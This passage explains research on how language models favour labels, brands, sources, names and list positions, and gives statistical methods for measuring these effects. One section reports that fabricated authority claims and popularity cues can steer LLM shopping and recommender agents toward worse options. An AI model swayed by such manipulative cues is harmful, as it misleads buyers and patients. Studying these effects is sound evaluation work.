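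A score near zero doesn't prove that a model chose products on their merits. A model that always picks the first product will also score 0 if each shop comes first equally often. Two of the smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored exactly 0.00 on products, and one possible reason is that they always picked the first one.

The effect of a source also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons on medical papers and 19% on computer vision papers. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. This looks more like relevant knowledge than a fixed preference for famous names. A medical journal's reviewers are better judges of a clinical trial than of an image-recognition method, and a shop that specialises in electronics may well handle faulty laptops better.

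Such an effect can be sensible but still too large. For pay, the recorded premium gives some idea of how much the title should matter. Khan and colleagues had no equivalent record for sources, and they take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. A record for sources could include how often shops deliver late or refuse refunds, and how often news outlets correct their stories, although careful outlets may also correct more of their mistakes.

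In one case, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its X account name, @apfactcheck. The quality of the source can't explain the difference, because both names belong to the same organisation. The model may not have linked the account to the organisation, or it may give less weight to social media posts than to articles.

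Khan and colleagues tested models on real news, using 3,855 entries from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The models had to pick the article with the highest journalistic standards. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, most of the larger models tended to follow the names in their choices. They often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about sources did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

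### When the label fills in a missing price

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, repeated the swap with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used real search results for products, accommodation and academic papers. For each of 12 models, they identified which websites it tended to prefer or avoid. They then paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. They ran each pair four times, in both orders with the true sources and in both orders with the sources exchanged.

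If $T_+$ is the share of choices that went to items with a preferred label and $T_-$ the share that went to items with an avoided label, the label effect is

$$T_+ - T_-$$

For products, the effect ranged from 19.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 64.7 for Llama-4-Maverick. If a model always picks one of the two items, 64.7 points means the preferred label won about 82% of the time. The effects were smaller for accommodation (2.5 to 24.1 points) and academic papers (8.8 to 21.4 points).

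Song and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes chose a product without a listed price on the grounds that the shop was usually cheap, so they were using the label to infer the missing price. To test this, the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products in a pair and repeated the choice with five models. Tulu-3-8B's preference for the favoured shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. An assumption about price therefore explains much of Tulu-3-8B's preference and very little of Qwen3.5-27B's. The rest may come from assumptions about delivery or returns, or from differences between the product descriptions.

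The models seem to be better at replacing an assumption than at ignoring one. Telling them that the shop had no relation to the price left their preference almost unchanged, much as Khan and colleagues' instruction had, but telling them that the *other* shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points.

A model that uses a shop's name to choose between products harms the buyer only when the name outweighs a real difference, not when it breaks a tie between equally good products. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases in which a model selected exactly one of them. In the median result, the worse item won 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. These items kept their original sources and descriptions, so the site's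 name may not explain the whole difference. Swapping the names on these unequal pairs would show how much the name explains.

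## Separating a label effect from ordinary sensitivity to wording

Changing an option's label also changes the prompt's wording. "AI engineer" and "software engineer" differ in meaning, but also in how common they are and how they split into tokens, so a model may answer differently after a label swap because of the wording rather than the label's meaning.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) argues that this problem affects every counterfactual prompt. To make a patient female, a tester can replace "he" with "she", add the word "female" or change the first name. A model may respond differently to each version, even though all three change the same fact. Statisticians call such an edit a *compound treatment*, because it combines the factor under test with the text that expresses it. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if every version of the edit has the same effect.

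Running the model at temperature zero doesn't remove its sensitivity to wording. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test in which models judged how urgently patients needed care, with and without an added phrase about the patient's background. Random sampling can't explain a changed answer in this test, but adding a phrase unrelated to the patient might have changed it too.

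### Seven answers out of 919

Yang and colleagues took 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA, after removing those in which gender matters clinically. They swapped every gendered word and counted how often an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence in each original question and counted the changed answers again.

The gender swap changed 137 of 919 answers (14.9%), and paraphrasing changed 130 (14.1%). A gap of seven answers could easily be chance. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, paraphrasing changed at least as many answers as the gender swap in 27.2% of the resamples. Someone who ran only the gender swap might report that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven, without knowing that paraphrasing changes nearly as many.

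The comparison shows only that the gender swap didn't change clearly more answers than rewording did. It doesn't show that gender affected exactly seven answers, because the two edits may have changed the answers to different questions, and many of the 137 changes could be real reactions to gender.

The paper's abstract gives only these figures. A second, larger model, with 70 billion parameters, produced a different result. It was less sensitive to both edits, but the gender swap changed more of its answers (68, or 7.4%) than paraphrasing did (55, or 6.0%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

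### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure what share of the prompt's tokens the targeted edit changes.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the original, the edited and the paraphrased prompt.
4. For each case, compute how far the answer moved under the edit and how far it moved under the paraphrase.
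5. Subtract the second figure from the first, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

Step 2 matters because models react more to bigger rewordings. In a test on medical advice, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers to one question, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A tester will therefore overstate an edit's effect if the comparison paraphrase changes much less text than the edit does, and understate it if the paraphrase changes much more.

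One prompt was a 58-token message from someone whose arms hurt after sneezing. The gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target percentage of changed tokens. It succeeded for 196 of 200 gender edits but for few of the edits that rewrote a large part of the message. When it failed, the researchers generally kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target.

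The example also shows a weakness of the method, since a "fairly intense" ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one. If paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, the baseline will be too high and a real effect may not exceed it.

Yang and colleagues checked that the method detects an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked each model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for another, far more often than under paraphrasing. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answer, as expected.

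### Three ways to measure a change

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. It is easy to compute and works with any model, but it doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let $P(k)$ be the probability of answer $k$ before the edit and $Q(k)$ its probability afterwards, and let $M(k)$ be the average of the two. Then

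$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. It registers every change in probability but not the direction.

For direction, Yang and colleagues use a *signed regression coefficient*. Suppose a model reads biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. The coefficient $\beta$ comes from

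$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that gender doesn't explain. The estimate of $\beta$ is simply the average of $d_i\Delta_i$. If making a person female lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and making a person male raises it by 0.5, both cases contribute −0.5. But if the swap to female lowers the log-odds in half of the biographies and raises it equally in the other half, the contributions cancel and the estimate is zero, even though gender affected every answer.

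The three measures can rank the same changes differently, as these invented yes/no answers show.

| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips? | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Yes | 0.007 | +0.40 |

The first change has the largest JSD but doesn't count towards the flip rate. The other two have the same JSD although they go in opposite directions.

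The JSD and this form of the regression require the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers, which some commercial models, such as Claude, don't expose. A tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times, but reliably telling 0.95 from 0.85 on a single question takes roughly 140 answers to each version. With many questions, fewer answers to each are enough. Two small sets of answers to the same prompt will usually differ a little, so the estimated JSD will be above zero even if the model's probabilities haven't changed. The tester has to compare it with what chance alone would produce.

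For written advice, the probability of the first token is weak evidence about the answer as a whole. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) offers a test that needs only sampled answers and their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Salary estimates are simpler to test because they are already numbers, so small changes can be seen without access to probabilities.

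### Medical advice and biographies

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or style of writing changed. Yang and colleagues repeated the model part of the study and added the paraphrase baseline. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. They edited the descriptions by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, or adding expressive language such as exclamations.

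The 120 tests covered every combination of four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. An edit had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing in only five of them, all of which tested expressive language on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, expressive language flipped 17 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

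The 120 tests apply five measures to the same answers from 24 combinations of edit, question and model, so they aren't independent. All five significant results came from two of those combinations. With only 100 descriptions and a strict threshold to allow for the number of tests, the study could also have missed modest effects. The study undermines the evidence that these models are especially sensitive to gender, but it doesn't show that they ignore gender.

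Comparing the edits with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect wasn't distinguishable from that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

The method did find a gender effect in biographies. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied how programs that infer occupations from online biographies treat men and women. Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from that paper's dataset, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Changing the person in a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, compared with a matched paraphrase. If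 a model had considered a biography equally likely to describe a professor or a nurse, that change would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

The models were so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped the answer for only about 31 more biographies than paraphrasing did, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's difference in flip rates wasn't significant, but its signed coefficient still was. A tester who looked only at flip rates could have missed a small but consistent effect.

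Yang and colleagues say that their method measures how sensitive a model is and doesn't determine whether it should be sensitive. For example, most nurses are women, so a person's gender is some evidence of whether they are a nurse, but it is no evidence in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

### When equal flip rates hide a direction

Suppose the 919 medical questions had been yes/no questions. Paraphrasing changes 130 answers, 66 to "yes" and 64 to "no". The gender swap changes 137 answers, 90 to "yes" and 47 to "no". (These splits are invented.) The flip rates are nearly equal, but the gender swap adds a net 43 "yes" answers, while paraphrasing adds a net two.

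*McNemar's test* uses these splits. If an edit has no systematic direction, each changed answer is equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 90 to 47 would then occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so such a split would be strong evidence of a directional effect.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why a flip rate is such a weak measure of direction. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a model answers "yes" under the old label and $p_1$ the probability under the new one. If a tester collects one answer under each label, the probability that the two differ is

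$$p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = \frac{1}{2}\left[2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)\right] + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

Half of the part in square brackets is how often two answers under the same label would differ, averaged over the two labels. The label adds only the square of its effect on the probability of "yes". If a new label raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.40, two answers under the same label differ 45% of the time on average, and answers under different labels differ 46% of the time. The label adds ten percentage points to the share of "yes" answers but only one to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues derived this for repeated answers to fixed prompts. The same algebra applies to rewording if the tester picks a new wording at random for each answer and averages $p_0$ and $p_1$ over the wordings.

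In simulations where a label raised the probability of "yes" by ten percentage points in every case, the flip rate was about 12%, less than one point above the rate expected without a label effect. McNemar's test detected the shift 94% of the time with 300 cases, but only 44% of the time with 100. When the label raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test almost never detected the effect, even with 300 cases. A tester therefore needs both a signed and an unsigned measure.

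Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. They compared 14 descriptions of a person with a reference description, a white man aged 60, and none had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But in the larger of the two models they tested, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73%. That average is signed, so shifts in random directions would mostly have cancelled. The tests against the paraphrase all ignored direction, so they show that the description didn't move the answers clearly further than rewording did, but leave open whether it moved them more consistently in one direction.

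However, rewording can also push answers in a consistent direction, so a signed average needs a baseline too. Yang and colleagues found this with Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. They measured the probability that GPT-2 Large, a much older model, would refuse treatment. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly changed the average probability in 5 of 28 comparisons, and paraphrasing did so in 18 of 28. In a separate regression that compared Asian with white patients, the apparent effect of race depended on which harmless edit served as the baseline. The signed coefficient was −0.087 and highly significant when the baseline was an irrelevant extra sentence, but −0.004 and indistinguishable from zero when it was a matched paraphrase.

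### A proposed control for job titles

The 10.17% rise that Trabelsi and colleagues found when they swapped whole job titles is a signed average over 495 pairs of jobs. Random reactions to wording would mostly cancel in such an average, so they probably don't explain the rise. A consistent reaction to something other than AI, such as any speciality or any fashionable technology, is a more plausible explanation. Trabelsi and colleagues say that a general bias towards high-tech work could explain their salary results, which is one reason they then compared AI programmes with other computing programmes.

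A *placebo label* can test such explanations for pay. It resembles the label under test in form and general associations but lacks the property being studied. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the patient's eye colour and an invented nationality as placebo labels in a small pilot on medical decisions. Eye colour changed 2 of 24 decisions and the invented nationality changed 1, while repeating the original prompt changed 5. Real demographic descriptions changed at most 6, which might have looked like a finding without these comparisons. The pilot covered only four patients, and the researchers had accidentally worded one step of the reference prompt differently, so it illustrates why such controls are useful but establishes little about the model.

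The following design for job titles is a proposal. A tester would take real descriptions of data engineering jobs and ask for a salary estimate under five titles, each in a new conversation:

- "data engineer", the reference
- "data engineer position", a rewording with the same meaning
- "payroll data engineer", an ordinary speciality
- "cloud data engineer", a fashionable technical speciality
- "AI data engineer", the label under test

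Each of the last four adds one word to the reference, though the tester should check that they also add similar numbers of tokens. She should also repeat the test with several wordings of the request. If $\hat{Y}_i^{L}$ is the estimate for job $i$ under title $L$ and $\hat{Y}_i^{0}$ is the estimate under the reference title, the effect of the title is

$$r_i^{L} = \ln\frac{\hat{Y}_i^{L}}{\hat{Y}_i^{0}}$$

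For each job, the tester can subtract the effect of another title from the effect of the AI title, then average and test these paired differences. The table shows four possible results, with invented average rises in the estimate.

| Reworded | Payroll | Cloud | AI | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Any extra word raises the estimate |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Any speciality raises it |
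| 0% | 1% | 10% | 10% | Fashionable technology raises it |
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 10% | AI raises it more than the other specialities do |

The tester needs pay records to tell whether any of these patterns shows bias, because placebo titles also carry information about pay. Suppose the model adds 10% for both cloud and AI, as in the third row, and that recorded pay is 10% higher for cloud jobs but 3% higher for AI jobs. The model's estimate is accurate for cloud jobs and too high for AI jobs, even though it treats the two words the same way. The tester should compare each rise with the recorded premium for that title before comparing the titles with each other. She should also use several fashionable placebos, such as "blockchain" and "cybersecurity", because the model's estimate for any one of them might be unusual.

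The rewording control needs both the average change and the typical size of a change, regardless of direction. If "data engineer position" typically moves individual estimates up or down by 8% but leaves the average unchanged, a 10% average rise under the AI title is still a real effect. But a user who compares one estimate for each title couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the AI label.

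A tester would need roughly 130 jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3% between the AI and cloud effects. This assumes that the difference varies across pairs as much as the title effect did in Trabelsi and colleagues' study. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 12% for that effect, after averaging over two descriptions and 11 models. Testing a single model would probably need more jobs, because one model's estimates vary more than an average over 11.

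## Testing choices in which the better option is known

A real job title carries information about pay, so we need pay records to judge whether a model gives the title too much weight. A *fixed-choice test* avoids the need for such records because the prompt contains a closed list of options and all the criteria for choosing among them.

The tester can make the options equal. Suppose two phone chargers each cost 20 dollars, deliver 30 watts and have a two-year guarantee. If a model picks one much more often than the other, something outside the stated criteria is affecting its choice.

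Alternatively, the tester can make one option *dominate* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If two chargers differ only in price, nothing in the task justifies recommending the more expensive one. A charger that is cheaper but slower wouldn't dominate, because the right choice would depend on how much the buyer cares about speed.

When two options are equal, even a tiny preference can affect which one the model picks, but that choice doesn't harm the user. A tester can detect harmful choices by making one option worse in some way and better in none, but only if the gap is small enough for the model's preference to outweigh it. A model that treats a famous name as worth three dollars will still pick a rival that is five dollars cheaper, so the tester should try several price gaps.

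The tester should also run the test with neutral names, because models sometimes misread a list. If a model picks the worse charger in 4% of trials under neutral names and in 9% when that charger has a famous brand, the brand accounts for only five of those nine percentage points.

### Separating preference from position

Many models favour whichever option the prompt lists first. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) measured this effect and a preference for women's names. Rozado gave each of 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then repeated the question in a fresh conversation with the names swapped. He did this for ten job descriptions in each of 70 professions, making 30,800 requests in total.

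As with swapped job titles, the exchange cancelled out any differences between the CVs. It also put the woman's name first in one presentation and second in the other. Let $f_1$ be the share of answers that choose the woman when she is listed first, and $f_2$ the share when she is listed second. Then

$$\text{share choosing the woman} = \frac{f_1+f_2}{2}, \qquad \text{share choosing the first CV} = \frac{f_1+(1-f_2)}{2}$$

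The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases and the first CV in 63.5%. If the models gave the same number of valid answers for each presentation, these totals imply the following rates.

| Listed first | Chose the woman | Chose the man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 56.9% | 43.1% |

Always listing the woman first would have shown a strong preference for women, and always listing the man first would have shown a preference for men. Only the average over both orders isolates the effect of the name. Here, the name moved choices 6.9 points from an even split, and position moved them 13.5 points.

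Neutral labels can also affect a model's choices. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. When he alternated which gender got which label, they chose men and women equally often. Without that step, the label's effect would have looked like a slight preference for men.

The CVs were of similar quality, so the 56.9% doesn't show how often a model would pass over a clearly better man. When the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. The name may act mostly as a tiebreaker. A ten-point scale could also hide small differences, because a model may give an 8 to two CVs that it doesn't assess as equally good.

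### When position hides a preference

A model that picks the first option in both orders may be indifferent, or it may have a preference too weak to overcome its bias towards the first position. The bias can make a model with a preference choose the option it rates lower, whereas it only breaks ties if the model is indifferent.

In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) separate these cases by changing the temperature. They first present the options in both orders at temperature zero. If the model picks the same option each time, they call its preference *robust*. If its choice changes with the order, they ask many more times at temperature 1, using each order equally often. If one option wins more than half of these trials, the model has a *fragile* preference for it, and an even split means the model is indifferent.

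Their worked example shows why this can succeed. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, whichever option comes first wins (5.2 against 5.1 for A, 5.3 against 5 for B), as would also happen if both were worth 5. Now suppose a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option.

| Values | Chance of B when A is first | Chance of B when B is first | Average |
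|---|---|---|---|
| A = 5, B = 5 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| A = 5, B = 5.1 | 37.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

The randomness sometimes cancels the advantage of coming first, and the small difference in value then affects the average. It takes roughly 120 answers to have an 80% chance of telling 62.5% from 50%.

Yin and colleagues applied the procedure to three models choosing wall colours for a child's room. They found a significant preference in eight of 12 pairs of colours at a temperature of 1. In a similar test on résumés, a model chose one résumé 60% of the time and the other 40%.

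These results don't show how often order decides a choice in practice, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs whose winner changed with the order. Their method also assumes that repeated choices at a higher temperature reveal the model's valuation. But if coming first helps B more than it helps A, B can win more than half of the trials even if the model doesn't value it more.

The position effect varied with the quality of the options. The models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first in the best of four quality tiers and the second in the other three. A tester therefore can't measure the effect once and subtract it from every result, but has to test each pair in both orders. Letting the models declare a tie didn't remove the effect.

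### One known brand among nine invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, used both equal and dominated options to study brands. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. They checked that the invented names didn't exist and that the models didn't recognise them.

When all ten products had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Random picks would have chosen it 10% of the time. But as with near-certain recommendations of AI, this result doesn't show how strong the preference is.

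To measure how strongly models favor real brands, Chu and Hou had them choose between a real brand and an invented one with better specifications. The models chose the real brand in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials, depending on the type of product. In a further experiment, Chu and Hou increased the invented brand's advantage in steps. When the specifications were identical, the models chose the invented brand 3.6% to 6.0% of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, they chose it 64% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients.

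They estimate that either a lead of 0.075 stars or a 7.3% discount would be enough for the invented brand to win half of the trials. They interpolated between identical specifications and the smallest advantage they tested, so the true thresholds could lie anywhere between the two.

The estimates also combine models that behave very differently. When the invented brand had the smallest lead in rating, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. The pooled threshold therefore understates how strongly Claude Sonnet favors known brands.

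Chu and Hou also calculated that product specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These percentages depend on which products the researchers include. If some products have very low ratings and others very high ones, ratings will explain most of the variation even if brand decides the order of every closely matched pair. Many real choices are between closely matched products, so the threshold is more informative than the 1.2%.

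### Adding popularity or authority to a worse product

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took slightly inferior products, job applicants and academic papers and added cues that could make them look attractive, such as known brands.

The researchers controlled how much worse the other options were. In the shopping tasks, the best product met all the buyer's requirements and each alternative missed exactly one. The best job applicant had the right education, experience and skills, and the others had two of the three. They ran each test once without a cue and once with a cue on one of the worse options, such as a claim that the product had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month.

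Tang and colleagues' *bias success rate* is the share of cases in which the model picks the option with the cue. Suppose a model picks a worse product in 8 of 100 tasks before the cue is added and in 25 after. The bias success rate is 25%, but the cue raised the product's share by only 17 percentage points.

They also report a *robustness rate*, the share of answers that stay the same after the cue. Because they ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, this rate needs a baseline from repeated runs without the cue.

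Tang and colleagues conclude that these cues often sway leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, even though the models can identify the best option. Their design assumes that a cue leaves the option's quality unchanged, but this isn't true of several cues. One is a 90% discount, and a product that misses one requirement may be the better buy at a tenth of the price. Another changes an applicant's history to include a degree from MIT and a senior job at Google, which would make most employers rate her education and experience more highly. Choosing these options may be correct given the information in the prompt.

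Other cues are clearly irrelevant, such as a note that a paper's author has pledged to save polar bears. A model that switches to a worse paper because of this note is making a mistake, so the results for irrelevant cues are better evidence of bias than an average over all cues.

Chu and Hou tested how marketing language affects models' choices between products with equal specifications. They described an invented brand persuasively and a known brand neutrally. Without persuasive language, the models chose the invented brand about 4% of the time. Claims of authority, such as a fabricated clinical trial, raised this to 73.3%, and user testimonials raised it to 50.7%. Appeals to scarcity raised it to only 11.6%, so sales pressure had little effect compared with statements that looked like evidence.

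By their estimate, a claim of authority was worth as much as 0.17 extra rating stars or a 15.3% discount. This suggests that such a claim could make a model choose a slightly worse product, but these trials compared only products with equal specifications. The effect also varied by model. Moderate claims worked on Claude Sonnet in 55% of trials, but more aggressive ones in only 8.8%.

A real clinical trial would be a good reason to prefer a face cream, and the prompt didn't tell the models that this one was fabricated. If they made a mistake, it was trusting the seller. A tester could check this with two versions of the prompt, one saying that an independent body had confirmed the trial and the other saying that it had found no record of it. A model that responds the same way to both is reacting to the wording rather than the evidence.

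When one invented brand used authority claims, the known brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands used them, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8%. The claims no longer set one competitor apart from another, so the models apparently went back to the familiar name. Counting recommendations in a market where everyone advertises this way could therefore make the claims look ineffective.

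Sponsorship is a related cue. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) describes an experiment in which adverts raised the promoted drug's share of the models' choices from 35.0% to 47.6% but had no clear effect when that drug was suboptimal.

### When reputation is fair evidence

Preferring CeraVe to an unknown brand with the same rating can be rational. The rating may come from only a few customers, and a company that has sold creams for years has a record that a new company lacks. A brand's reputation is most useful when the prompt leaves out something important, such as whether the product causes a rash after a month.

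The usual statistical way to combine a brand's record with a product's reviews is a weighted average:

$$\hat q = \frac{n r + k m}{n + k}$$

Here $r$ is the average rating from $n$ reviews, $m$ is the rating expected from the brand alone, and $k$ is the number of reviews that expectation counts for. Suppose one expects 4.4 stars from a known brand and 4.0 from an unknown one, with $k = 20$ for both. If both products have 4.5 stars from 20 reviews, the estimates are 4.45 and 4.25, so the known brand is the better choice. With 2,000 reviews each, the estimates differ by only about 0.004 stars.

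To rank equal with the known brand, the unknown brand needs a rating lead of $k(m_1 - m_0)/n$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the expected ratings for the known and unknown brands. In this example, that lead is 0.4 stars when each brand has 20 reviews, 0.04 with 200 and 0.004 with 2,000.

This suggests a test of whether a model treats reputation as evidence. The tester would give both products the same number of reviews, raise that number in steps and find the lead that the unknown brand needs at each step. If the model treats reputation as evidence, the lead should shrink as reviews accumulate. If the lead stays the same, the model is probably favouring the familiar name. Chu and Hou gave the invented brand more reviews than its rival, so their result shows that models value reviews but not whether they treat reputation as evidence.

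Reputation should also matter less when buyers can learn most of what they need from the specifications. Chu and Hou repeated their experiment with USB cables and batteries, which are easier to compare than skincare. With identical specifications, the invented brands won 0.8% of trials, compared with 4.6% for skincare. When the invented brands had the smallest lead in rating, they won 55.6%, compared with 64.3% for skincare. So the models relied on brand names at least as much for cables and batteries as for skincare. However, badly made cables and batteries can be dangerous, so buyers still have some reason to prefer a known maker.

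Popularity is weaker evidence than it looks when it comes from advertising or earlier recommendations. If models recommend a product because it sells well, their recommendations raise its sales and give them more reason to recommend it. Sales figures then reflect the models' earlier recommendations as well as buyers' experience.

### Medicines with the same active ingredient

Reputation should matter very little when a regulator has already checked that two medicines work the same way. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and colleagues studied how models choose between such medicines in a paper published in *Nature Health* on 26 October 2026.

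AGI's *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a disease and an active ingredient and asked each for up to three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers combined 123 pairs of disease and ingredient with 1,440 social and demographic profiles to make 177,120 scenarios, and the models gave about 883,000 answers. Each pair had 5.5 approved products on average, but the most frequently recommended one received 97.5% of first choices.

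The 97.5% figure measures how concentrated the recommendations were, not how often the models chose brand-name drugs. The most recommended product for a given ingredient could be a generic, a copy that other companies may sell once the patent expires. 24tv.ua's *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов* wrongly reports the figure as the share of cases in which models put a commercial brand first and ignored identical but cheaper drugs.

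Concentration isn't a fault in itself either. The scenarios for a given pair differed in the patient's background, which usually doesn't affect which version of an ingredient is best, unless the patient can't afford some versions.

It is also unclear how many of the products were equivalent. A tablet and an injection can contain the same ingredient without being interchangeable. The FDA considers two products therapeutically equivalent only if they also have the same form, strength and route of administration, and deliver the ingredient to the body at the same rate and to the same extent. The reported design fixes the disease and the ingredient, which doesn't guarantee equivalence. A model that recommends a once-daily capsule over a tablet taken three times a day could be giving good advice.

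The models mostly chose brand-name drugs, products that were prominent in Google searches and products with their own Wikipedia pages. These features tend to occur together because the original brand usually reaches the market first and has the largest advertising budget. naTemat's *AI faworyzuje popularne leki. Konsekwencje dla pacjentów mogą być poważne* notes that the study found an association but didn't prove that online visibility causes the recommendations.

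The question may also have encouraged brand names, because it asked for an approved product and "sertraline" names an ingredient that many companies sell. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of advice on mental health, counted which names models use for three drugs. Of 5,974 answers that mentioned sertraline, only 49 used the brand name Zoloft alone, and another 1,370 used both names. For lisdexamfetamine, 76.3% of answers included the brand name Vyvanse. Models also used Zoloft more often with patients (35.3%) than with clinicians (16.5%), perhaps because patients are more likely to know the drug by that name. A model may therefore mention a brand to identify a drug rather than to recommend buying the expensive version.

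24tv.ua reports that the models agreed with doctors' actual prescriptions in 29.7% of answers and chose the most expensive option in 74.5% of cases. These figures are best treated as unconfirmed, given the site's mistake about the 97.5%. Agreement with prescribers is also a poor measure of accuracy if the records list a generic and the model names the equivalent brand, because that counts as a disagreement even though the patient would get the same treatment, perhaps at a much higher price.

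Price is the clearest reason to object to the models' choices. The researchers simulated what would happen if purchases followed the models' recommendations, using ingredients with complete price data. Annual costs rose by about 55.6 million dollars, or 1,019%, which implies an increase from about 5.5 million to 61 million dollars. The original amount is tiny compared with total US spending on medicines, so the percentage describes a small part of the market, and a few ingredients could account for much of the increase. As AGI points out, the simulation doesn't include everything that happens between prescription and purchase. For example, US pharmacists can often replace a brand with a generic.

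Some of the recommended products were no longer on sale, so any available equivalent would be better for the patient, regardless of price. The frequency of these recommendations would be a cleaner measure of error than the concentration figure.

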